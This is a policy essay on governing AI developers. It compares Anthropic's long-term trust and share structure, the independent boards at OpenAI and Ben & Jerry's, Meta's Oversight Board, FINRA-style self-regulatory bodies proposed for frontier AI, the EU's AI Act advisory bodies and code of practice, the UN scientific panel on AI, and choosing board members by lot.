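|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, up to 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
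| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the directors the trust doesn't elect | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |

Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg also reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, so the seven founders together own about a tenth of it. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company and still 50.1 per cent of the general vote. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the votes of their special share are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The special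 share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

Together, the trust and the founders can therefore choose every director, and outside investors can't choose any unless the founders disagree. When managers make a safety decision, this protects them from shareholders who want a faster release. If the founders want a faster release, the only protection comes from the four directors the trust selects.

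Morley and his co-authors explain that a supermajority of shareholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority grows over time. They call this a failsafe that protects investors. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and think it makes the trustees much less likely to provoke a crisis.

The founders' new share of the votes may have changed who can overrule the trust. If changing the trust took two-thirds of all votes and the founders' 50.1 per cent counted, the founders would need about a third of the remaining votes, and the other shareholders could never reach two-thirds without them. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trustees have less reason to worry about angry investors than Fried and Reiter supposed in May, before Anthropic published the new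 structure, and more reason to worry about the founders.

Nobody knows how the trust would behave in a serious dispute, because it hasn't had one in public. That may be because the trustees and managers agree about most things, or because the trustees give way early. Frazier calls choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

### Guardians who do too much

Critics usually expect bodies like these to be too timid, because their members have nothing to gain from a fight while founders, investors and staff with shares all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter agree, but add that people who appoint themselves, answer to nobody and can override investors may also do too much, and may damage their own cause along with the company. Fried and Reiter have found only three companies with such guardians where the mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests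 from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board on which independent directors held nine of the 11 seats. Only those directors could replace or remove one another. They were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say that in 2008 they stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont.

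In July 2020 the directors of Ben & Jerry's told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, and in May 2021 they apparently concluded that selling the ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Israeli law forbids a business to refuse customers because of where they live, so the company's Israeli licensee couldn't just stop these sales. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's therefore announced that it would not renew his licence. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the directors publicly contradicted him. Boycotts of Unilever followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the directors and Unilever went to court.

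Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and its chief executive resigned. Some of that loss must have had other causes, since investors also disliked Unilever's failed bid for a healthcare business in early 2022. Unilever then gave the licensee everything he needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories permanently. The directors therefore hurt the owner and caused the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes their paper discusses.

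They see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the investors' stake, and several researchers with a reputation for caring about safety, including Sutskever, later left to start competing companies. This part of the argument is weaker. If the dismissal wasn't about safety, as the later review found, the directors weren't pursuing that mission when they acted. It also isn't clear that safety suffered, because the researchers who left could continue their work elsewhere and no one knows what OpenAI would have done if the directors had not acted.

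### Independence, accountability or a lack of allies

Independence alone doesn't explain the failures. The Ben & Jerry's directors were as independent of Unilever in 2008, when by their own account they saved a factory, as they were in 2021. But their independence meant that nobody could remove them when they took up a much more divisive cause. Fried and Reiter argue that this cause lay outside the company's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainability and charity. The directors disagreed, and the agreement with Unilever gave them primary responsibility for the mission.

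The power to dismiss directors would have solved only part of the problem. If Unilever could have dismissed Ben & Jerry's independent directors in 2021, the dispute would have ended sooner and cost its shareholders less. But the ice cream would still have been on sale in the Palestinian territories, so the dismissals would not have served the mission as the directors understood it. At OpenAI, investors with the same power would presumably have removed the directors and restored Altman, much as happened anyway.

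Fried and Reiter's better argument for the switch is that it deters guardians from starting such fights, but it would also deter them from starting a fight they should start. They admit that Anthropic's switch makes its guardians more likely to do too little. How much that matters depends on how dangerous AI is. If Christiano's estimates are anywhere near right, an overcautious board that wastes investors' money is a much smaller problem than one too timid to intervene. If AI turns out to be about as dangerous as ordinary software, the investors have the better case.

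An AI company can also be accountable to someone other than its investors. The Ben & Jerry's dispute was partly about whether a decision fell within the mission, and an arbitrator whom both sides had accepted in advance could have ruled on that before any announcement. An AI company could use the same procedure if its safety committee and managers disagreed about the limits of the committee's power. The arbitrator would have to rule within days, though, or the company could win by waiting.

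A lack of allies explains the OpenAI case better. The directors had full legal authority, but the people they needed to run the company wanted Altman back. A director elected by the staff could at least have warned the others how employees would react. But since most of the staff supported Altman, the warning would more likely have prevented his dismissal than made it succeed. A constituency defends a board only if it wants roughly what the board wants, and staff who own shares may want something else.

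Many campaigners supported Ben & Jerry's, but they couldn't stop Unilever from making a deal with the licensee. Allies need power that the company can't avoid, such as a legal right, a vote or work only they can do. OpenAI's foundation may have gained such allies in the attorneys general, so long as they remain willing to use their authority against a large employer.

Two failures can't settle which explanation is right. Even if such boards failed only half the time, there would be a one-in-four chance that the first two both failed. Fried and Reiter's category is also narrow. They leave out the foundation-controlled Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the trust-controlled Hershey because those companies' missions fit well with investors' interests. One can reasonably conclude that independent guardians are risky when mission and profit conflict sharply, but not that representatives would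 have handled the same conflict better.

Fried and Reiter also raise a problem that a better board can't solve. If only one or two companies have guardians, competitors without them will take whatever business those companies refuse. A board that halts a release may then achieve little more than a delay.

### Google's council and Meta's Oversight Board

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-person external council to advise it on AI ethics. One member withdrew, and Google closed the council on 4 April, before its first meeting. The main objection was to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter calling for her removal because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Some also objected to a member who ran a drone company.

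Google had tried to include a range of opinion without saying whether the members were experts or representatives. James wasn't an expert on AI, so she made most sense as a representative of conservatives, but no conservative group had chosen her. Her critics saw the seat as Google's endorsement of her views. The World Commission on Dams had members who were at least as divisive, but groups in the dispute over dams had helped choose them. Google announced a finished list, and no one outside the company was committed to defending it.

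Meta's Oversight Board has lasted much longer. The company, then called Facebook, chose the board's first four co-chairs and worked with them to choose the other original members. The first 20 members took office in 2020. Members are independent experts such as lawyers, journalists and former politicians. They are paid by a separate trust, to which the company initially gave $130 million. The company promised to obey their rulings on individual posts and accounts, but their recommendations on general policy are only advice.

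Their hardest early case was Donald Trump's account, which Facebook had suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. That May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules didn't provide for indefinite suspensions, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook changed the suspension to two years. The board also disclosed that Facebook had refused to answer seven of its 46 questions. It could therefore criticise the company that financed it and get a penalty changed, but it couldn't force the company to hand over information.

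In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech. The Oversight Board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. Meta had followed the board's rulings on individual cases but then changed the underlying rules on its own. Perhaps the board has survived partly because obeying it requires Meta to give up so little. An equivalent panel at an AI company would make binding rulings on individual customers but have no say over what the next model can do.

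### No mediators and few elected directors

None of the four companies has put a professional mediator on these bodies, and none has a director elected by workers, users or the public. Some other companies that build AI do have worker directors. SAP, the German software company, has them because of Germany's codetermination system rather than as a way to govern AI. At the four companies, the only constituency with its own elected director was Anthropic's investors, who chose Razavi before the company went public.

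Anthropic's employees have come closest to a constituency vote through their Class E stock, which carries no share of profits and doesn't elect directors. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it before the listing as giving them a tie-breaking vote on some corporate issues. As stockholders, employees can use this vote for their own purposes, whereas a worker director would owe loyalty to the whole company.

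If the founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz's reading implies, the trustees have potential allies that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. But Anthropic's employees can only protect the trust if they value its purpose more than their shares and their loyalty to the founders.

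## Bodies set over the whole AI industry

A board inside one company can halt that company's release, but a competitor may then launch something similar. In 2026 several people therefore proposed a single body to set safety rules for all the leading developers. Most borrowed from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers in the United States. FINRA is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. According to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), companies must join and fund such a body, and its rules have the force of law. Congress has also used the model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

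### How FINRA fills its board

FINRA lists ten industry governors, 11 public governors and its chief executive on its current board. An older FINRA list has 12 public governors, the number Thomas uses, and in 2017 there were 13. Industry has kept ten seats throughout, so the public governors' lead has shrunk from three seats to one. FINRA's by-law *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires only that public governors outnumber industry governors. But a majority of the 22 members is 12, so if each side voted as a bloc, the public governors would need the chief executive's vote to pass anything.

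Brokerage firms elect seven of FINRA's ten industry governors, with small firms choosing three, large firms three and mid-size firms one. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* describes this formula as a way to end the power struggles between large and small firms at FINRA's predecessor. Each large firm has far more weight than each small one, since 156 large firms shared three seats in April 2026 while 2,847 small firms shared another three, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). A nominating committee can propose candidates. Others from firms of the relevant size can run if 3 per cent of the firms in that size group support them, which in 2026 meant five large firms or 86 small ones.

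The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from candidates the nominating committee recommends. FINRA's by-law *The Nominating Committee* requires this committee to have at least as many public governors as industry governors.

The seven elected governors are constituency representatives, and their voters can replace them after three years. The public governors are independents, although their title suggests that they represent the public. Savers and investors do not vote for them, and industry governors help choose them. The main requirement is that they have no "material business relationship" with a broker or a self-regulatory organisation.

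### Composition drift

In their Council on Foreign Relations essay *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) report continuing concern about "composition drift" at FINRA. Public members' conflicts of interest can change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities, even if the number of public seats stays the same.

In *The Dark Side of Self-Regulation*, Edwards (2017) found that FINRA's public governors often sat on the boards of financial companies at the same time. Stoltmann and Edwards then reviewed the public governors by name in *FINRA Governance Review* and had significant concerns about five of the 13. One was the chairman, who had first joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor. He became "non-industry" in 2005 and "public" in 2006 while working for the same insurance company. Another public governor owned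 about $1.3 million of shares in Blackstone, an investment company that relies on brokers to sell some of its funds. FINRA's own rules for settling customers' disputes would have barred two of the people reviewed, one of whom had recently left the board, from serving as public arbitrators.

Stoltmann and Edwards were not neutral, since Stoltmann was president of an association of lawyers who represent investors in claims against the securities industry, and Edwards was one of the association's directors. Ties to the industry also don't show how anyone voted. But some public governors still have such ties. The 11 on FINRA's current list include former executives of two securities firms, Piper Sandler and Morgan Stanley, and three former securities regulators. One works for a teachers' pension fund, and the list shows nobody from an investors' group.

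Some evidence suggests that FINRA is lenient. *The Untouchables of Self-Regulation* counted 1,645 disciplinary matters against firms, of which only seven involved misconduct by their investment bankers, and concluded that FINRA offers no credible deterrent to such misconduct. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI* that a former head of enforcement thinks the fines are too low. A consultancy that advises securities litigators found that FINRA labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year it could, though the consultancy thought at least 13 deserved the label. None of this evidence links the leniency to particular governors, and a body that depends on the industry for its money and much of its expertise might be lenient whoever sat on its board.

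Critics have suggested two ways to choose better public governors. *Self-Regulation's Dark Side* (Edwards, 2016) proposes that the SEC or another agency appoint them, as happens at the body that oversees company auditors. This would produce independents whom the industry hadn't picked. In 2007 the Massachusetts securities regulator wanted investors' organisations, such as the Consumer Federation of America, to help select them, which would produce something close to constituency representatives.

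Edwards's method works only if the agency actively oversees the board's governance. Stoltmann and Edwards cite a 2012 report by Congress's auditors, which found that the SEC had done little or nothing to oversee FINRA's governance. The SEC checked that the board had the right mix of seats but did not examine its members' conflicts of interest. A supervisor that only counts seats won't notice composition drift.

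### Who would sit on an AI version

Thomas first proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation on 2 June, a day after a White House order on advanced AI. Anthropic and Google published frameworks the same month, and Google's followed the FINRA model. In July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop it.

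Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, attracted the most attention with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a standards body that would test the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first but would later have to pass the tests to sell in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the dangers became serious enough. Its board would include both leading independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish models for anyone to download.

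Hassabis doesn't say how many seats each group would have or who would fill them. Kahn presumes the AI companies would have seats too. Open-source developers have a good claim to be heard. They can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a rule written for companies that keep models on their own servers may not suit them. But they are also developers, and have no particular reason to speak for the people a model might harm.

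He thinks society as a whole, not technologists alone, should settle the economic and philosophical questions that AI raises. His standards body would leave those questions to others and focus on technical tests. That division is hard to maintain, because setting the pass mark for a test of how much an AI system helps with biological weapons partly means deciding how much risk the public should bear.

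Thomas pays much more attention to the board. Developers would elect the industry governors, because a seat for each company would make the board too large and let each company push for rules that hurt its rivals. Independents would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas considers this protection especially important because a recent Supreme Court ruling lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

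Thomas's independents would have to understand AI but, unlike Hassabis's, wouldn't need to be eminent scientists, because expert staff would write the rules and carry out the tests. The board would approve the rules and hear disputes. He therefore wants its members to have judgement, political skill and experience of challenging powerful people, and says the right person would resemble an activist investor more than a famous academic. The governors would partly resemble expert mediators, since they would have to command respect across the industry, but they would still be judges because they would vote and rule on violations.

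The research on outside directors supports part of this, since they tend to help where they can easily learn about the business. A clever generalist who can't question a safety test would depend entirely on the staff. Thomas's partial answer is for each company to name safety officers, who would sit together on a standing committee and could take a warning straight to the board. The officers would still work for the companies they were warning about, although a professional licence from the new body might make it easier for them to find work elsewhere.

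### Thomas's double approval

Thomas's most original rule is for choosing new independents. A nominating committee with an independent majority would put forward a candidate, who would then need a majority of the industry governors and, separately, a majority of the sitting independents. The supervising agency could veto the choice but wouldn't have to confirm it.

Suppose the board has 12 independents and 10 industry governors, and one independent's term is ending. The figures below assume that everyone votes and that a tie counts as a refusal.

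| Who votes on the candidate | Votes needed to approve | Votes enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| Ten industry governors | 6 | 5 |
| 11 independents, if the seat is already empty | 6 | 6 |
| 12 independents, if the departing member still votes | 7 | 6 |

Neither side can appoint an independent on its own. A well-known critic of the AI companies would lose even with the support of all 11 remaining independents and four industry governors, which is 15 of the 21 votes. A former AI executive backed by all ten industry governors and five of the independents would lose with the same total. Only candidates whom both sides can tolerate can be elected. In arbitration, the two sides often choose a neutral chair in much the same way.

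The independents have slightly more power than the industry governors because they control the nominating committee. Industry governors can reject the committee's candidates repeatedly, but they can't put forward their own without its approval.

The industry governors may be able to gain a majority just by refusing candidates for the independent seats. Thomas doesn't say what happens to a seat while the two sides disagree. If terms lasted five years, two or three of the 12 independent seats would come up each year. Two empty seats would tie the board at ten against ten, and a third would give the industry governors a majority. Five of them could bring this about in little more than a year by turning down every candidate.

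FINRA avoids the problem for its elected governors by letting them stay until a successor takes over. An AI body could do the same for independents, but then six of the 12 could keep their colleagues in office by refusing successors. Alternatively, the supervisor could choose from the committee's list after, say, 90 days. That would give more power to an agency the president controls, which Thomas wants to avoid, but it would also give both sides a reason to agree before the deadline.

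The size of the independents' lead also matters once they are in office. On a board of 12 independents and ten industry members, one independent who sides with the industry produces an 11–11 tie, and the rule fails. With 13 independents and ten industry members, two independents must side with the industry to defeat a rule. Thomas treats a lead of two or three as equally acceptable, but a lead of three makes it considerably harder for the industry to stop a rule.

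Elections may also separate companies from their governors less than Thomas hopes. FINRA's large-firm class alone has 156 voters. An AI body would start with far fewer, because Thomas would admit only developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, and he says only a handful of models now reach that level. If five developers each effectively controlled two of the ten industry seats, any three of them could block an independent. Thomas also worries about companies owning shares in one another, and Google has a stake in Anthropic.

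But companies have different interests, and Thomas expects each to want the rules enforced against its rivals, so the industry governors might rarely vote as a bloc on enforcement. They have more reason to agree about appointments, since none of them gains from a governor who is strict with every company.

Double approval might make composition drift permanent. Once the first independents had served their terms, every independent on the board would have won the votes of at least six industry governors. The people Stoltmann and Edwards wanted at FINRA, who had records of arguing for investors, would be among the first rejected. Those approved would not necessarily be captured by the industry, and a rule that the companies respect may achieve more than a stricter one they fight in court. But double approval favours candidates whose views fall between those of the industry and the existing independents,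 and the public's preferences could lie outside that range.

The first independents can't be chosen this way, because there would be nobody to approve them. Thomas suggests that Congress name them in the law, or that a committee drawn from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politicians select them. The committee would give civil society a say once, at the beginning, but the effects would last because the first independents would vote on their successors.

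### Separate jobs and a neutral convener

Nguyen and colleagues doubt that any arrangement of seats will be enough. They compare companies that pay for their own safety tests with companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the ratings lost the public's trust. They would split the work between separate institutions. Funders outside the industry would pay the people who define what "safe" means, and AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Organisations with a record of serving the public would do the testing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing a national security research institute such as RAND with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

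A split like this addresses a weakness in the other plans, because a company that disliked a standard couldn't threaten to withdraw the standard-setters' money. Each institution would still need a board, though, and the essay gives much less detail than Thomas does about how the institutions would choose their boards.

Nguyen and colleagues also ask for constituency seats for allied governments and public interest organisations. They argue that officials in Brussels or Tokyo are unlikely to accept safety certificates from an American body that the industry funds, and that the public won't trust a body that tests for cyberattacks but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They want input legitimacy because American companies need other people to believe the certificates.

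Seats for allied governments would run into a problem that Thomas raises about foreign companies, which is that foreign nationals can't get the US security clearances they would need to see tests for cyber or biological weapons. Nguyen and colleagues propose giving the secret details to a small cleared group and publishing ratings for everyone else. An allied government's representative might then vote to certify a model without seeing the most important evidence, which would make the seat less valuable.

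The essay comes closest to proposing a mediator, but to help design the body, not to sit on its board. It argues that the industry can supply money and staff but not "its own neutral convener". A small coalition would bring the companies and the government together to draft the plan. A mediator makes sense at this stage because nobody yet holds a seat they might lose.

| | Who would sit | Who would pay |
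|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Independent technical experts, open-source representatives, perhaps others | Mostly the industry |
| Thomas | Elected industry governors and a majority of independents whom both sides accept | A charge on companies that supply computing power |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Seats for allied governments and public interest groups, among others | Outside money for standards, industry money for tools |

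### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies have moved ahead without settling these questions. The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for cooperation on testing in September 2026. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

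Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the name is provisional and that the working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. The body's standards would cover how companies test models before release and how they report safety incidents, and it would decide what outside auditors need for certification. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order didn't win enough support inside the administration.

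The reports don't cover who would sit on the authority's board or how it would enforce its standards. Enforcement affects what a board can do. Brokers can't leave FINRA and stay in business, so its public governors can, in principle, outvote them. If AI companies can leave a voluntary authority whenever they like, each can in practice veto strict rules by leaving, even if independents hold a majority on the board. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, made a related objection to Hassabis's plan in July. Bengio wanted a precise timetable for making the rules mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies had met them.

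Austin objects that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the new authority has no such overseer. She also describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the leading AI companies signed in September. It gives them federal approval to meet regularly and set safety standards, which she thinks resembles an informal exemption from competition law. But the government could withdraw that approval if the companies used the meetings to slow AI development. She thinks a few executives and officials are privately making decisions that should involve the public.

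Austin's criticism of the missing supervisor is strong, although the SEC's neglect of FINRA's governance shows that having one guarantees little. Her demand for representation is harder to turn into board seats. A supervisor that answers to elected politicians would represent the public in one sense, and the companies say they first wanted one. If representation means seats for unions, consumers or users, someone has to decide which groups count and how each would choose its member. FINRA's public governors show the risk of reserving seats for the public without settling those questions.

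### Europe's separate forum and panel

The European Union deals with the problem by keeping the two kinds of adviser apart. Its AI Act of 2024 sets up an advisory forum of industry, start-ups, small companies, academics and civil society. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and gives permanent places to the EU agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and to three standards organisations. Members elect two co-chairs from among themselves and meet at least twice a year.

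By contrast, the members of a scientific panel must be independent of every AI provider, take instructions from no one, and declare their interests publicly. They help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at the European level, it can send the office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then demand information from the company or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to.

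This arrangement gives experts a formal role on a question of fact, whether a particular model looks dangerous, and gives stakeholders a hearing on everything else. Unlike FINRA's public governors, members know whether they are there as experts or as stakeholders. The drawback is that nobody has to reconcile the two kinds of advice publicly. If the panel thinks a risk is small and consumer groups think it is unacceptable, Commission officials decide between them, and the consumer groups never bargain directly with the companies.

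The forum is also less representative than it sounds. The Commission appoints its members from stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI, so a trade union can't send whomever it likes. This probably makes discussion better informed, but a union would have little reason to feel bound by the forum's advice if the Commission had rejected its preferred member.

### A code that experts drafted among a thousand participants

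The closest thing in AI to expert brokering is the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which details how companies can comply with the AI Act. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly a thousand people from AI companies, universities, rights groups, publishers and national governments took part. Between September 2024 and July 2025 the chairs held meetings, collected written comments and published three drafts before the final text.

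The chairs combined jobs that mediators usually keep separate. They listened to the parties and looked for wording that most could accept, but they were mainly specialists in AI, law and policy, and they wrote the text themselves. They could complete the code without the participants' agreement, and it would stand even if a company refused to sign. An environmental regulator's facilitator, by contrast, has to satisfy everyone in the negotiation.

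The Act made signing the code more attractive because a company that refuses must still comply with the Act and find another way to prove it. The Commission could also have imposed common rules if the process had failed. Both made the alternative to a settlement worse, which in the bargaining models makes a settlement easier to reach.

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Most of the leading Western developers therefore accepted the same safety commitments. It is less certain how much they changed their behaviour, since several already had their own safety policies.

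Groups that had no signature to withhold were less satisfied. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that the big developers had privileged access. The companies attended special workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups were mostly limited to large online meetings and written comments. Organisations of authors, musicians and publishers also objected that the final copyright chapter did little to protect them.

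The workshops can be defended on the grounds that the companies knew things about their own models that the chairs needed to learn, and that they would have to carry out the commitments. The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model also hears the parties privately, but does so with both sides. The chairs could easily have offered rights groups and copyright holders private sessions of the same length, which would have made the complaint much weaker.

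A professional mediator would face the same pressure, because anyone whose success depends on signatures has a reason to spend time on the people who might not sign. The weaker parties then need either their own veto or a rule that guarantees them equal time.

### A scientific panel for the world

At the United Nations, legitimacy depends partly on which countries take part. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and the selection must balance regions and sexes. The panel's annual summary of the evidence is meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

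In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the first 40 members by 117 votes to two. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, voted against them with Paraguay and objected that the UN was exceeding its role.

The selection rules are meant to give the panel both scientific rigour and political legitimacy, but these goals can conflict because AI expertise is concentrated in a few countries and companies. If the Secretary-General chose only the 40 most accomplished researchers, most would probably come from the United States, China and a few rich countries, and governments elsewhere would have good reason to ignore their report. The limit of two members per nationality prevents a few countries from dominating the panel, but it also excludes some of the people who know most about the newest models.

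Regional balance may reduce the panel's rigour only slightly, because a panel that reviews existing evidence doesn't need 40 people who could each build an AI model. It does need enough of them to recognise a flawed test, and researchers from different regions may notice harms that others miss, such as a model being safe in English but not in Swahili. The gain in legitimacy is also limited, because with 193 UN member states and 40 seats, at least 153 countries have no citizen on the panel unless some members have dual citizenship.

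The UN also keeps bargaining between governments out of the panel by holding it in a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which includes other stakeholders. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, scientists write the reports but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and can soften the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later. Skipping this step makes the AI panel faster and more independent, but it also loses that commitment from governments, which would have been most useful with a government that opposed the panel from the start.

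### Choosing members by lot

In every method so far, someone appoints or elects the members and can use that choice to gain influence. In *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, Conti and Seele (2023) propose drawing members by lot instead. They think that many companies created ethics boards for show, and that the usual reforms still leave experts and management in charge. Their "qualified informed lotteries" combine a random draw with public deliberation like that of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a question together before giving their view.

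A lottery directly addresses composition drift, because nobody can win a seat by pleasing the industry and a member drawn for one term can't expect reappointment. A company would also find it harder to fill the board with friendly professors.

A board chosen at random is too small to resemble the public reliably. If 30 per cent of people wanted AI development stopped altogether, supporters of a halt would have a majority on about one in ten randomly chosen boards of nine, but almost never in an assembly of 99. Organisers can correct for age, sex and region, but correcting for opinions about AI is harder, because people may misstate their views to improve their chances of selection.

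Taking part is also voluntary. Usually only a small share of the people invited to a citizens' assembly reply, and those with strong opinions, free time or an interest in politics are more likely to accept. Payment and childcare help reduce this bias, but the people willing to serve on a board that meets for years may differ even more from those who decline.

Requiring a qualification makes the members more competent but brings back some of the influence that the lottery was supposed to remove. If everyone in the draw needs a background in computer science, most of the people drawn will have worked for technology companies or might like to. If a committee decides who is qualified, the industry can try to influence the committee, and the lottery prevents favouritism only among the people the committee admits.

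A randomly chosen member also represents people only by resembling them. A nurse on the board hasn't promised anything to other nurses, who can't instruct or recall her. She could follow her own opinions, as some Facebook users in Pan and colleagues' experiment feared jurors would. A period of study before each decision might ease that fear, but it would give whoever writes the briefing papers a great deal of influence. For an unreleased model, much of that material would have to come from the company that wants to release it.
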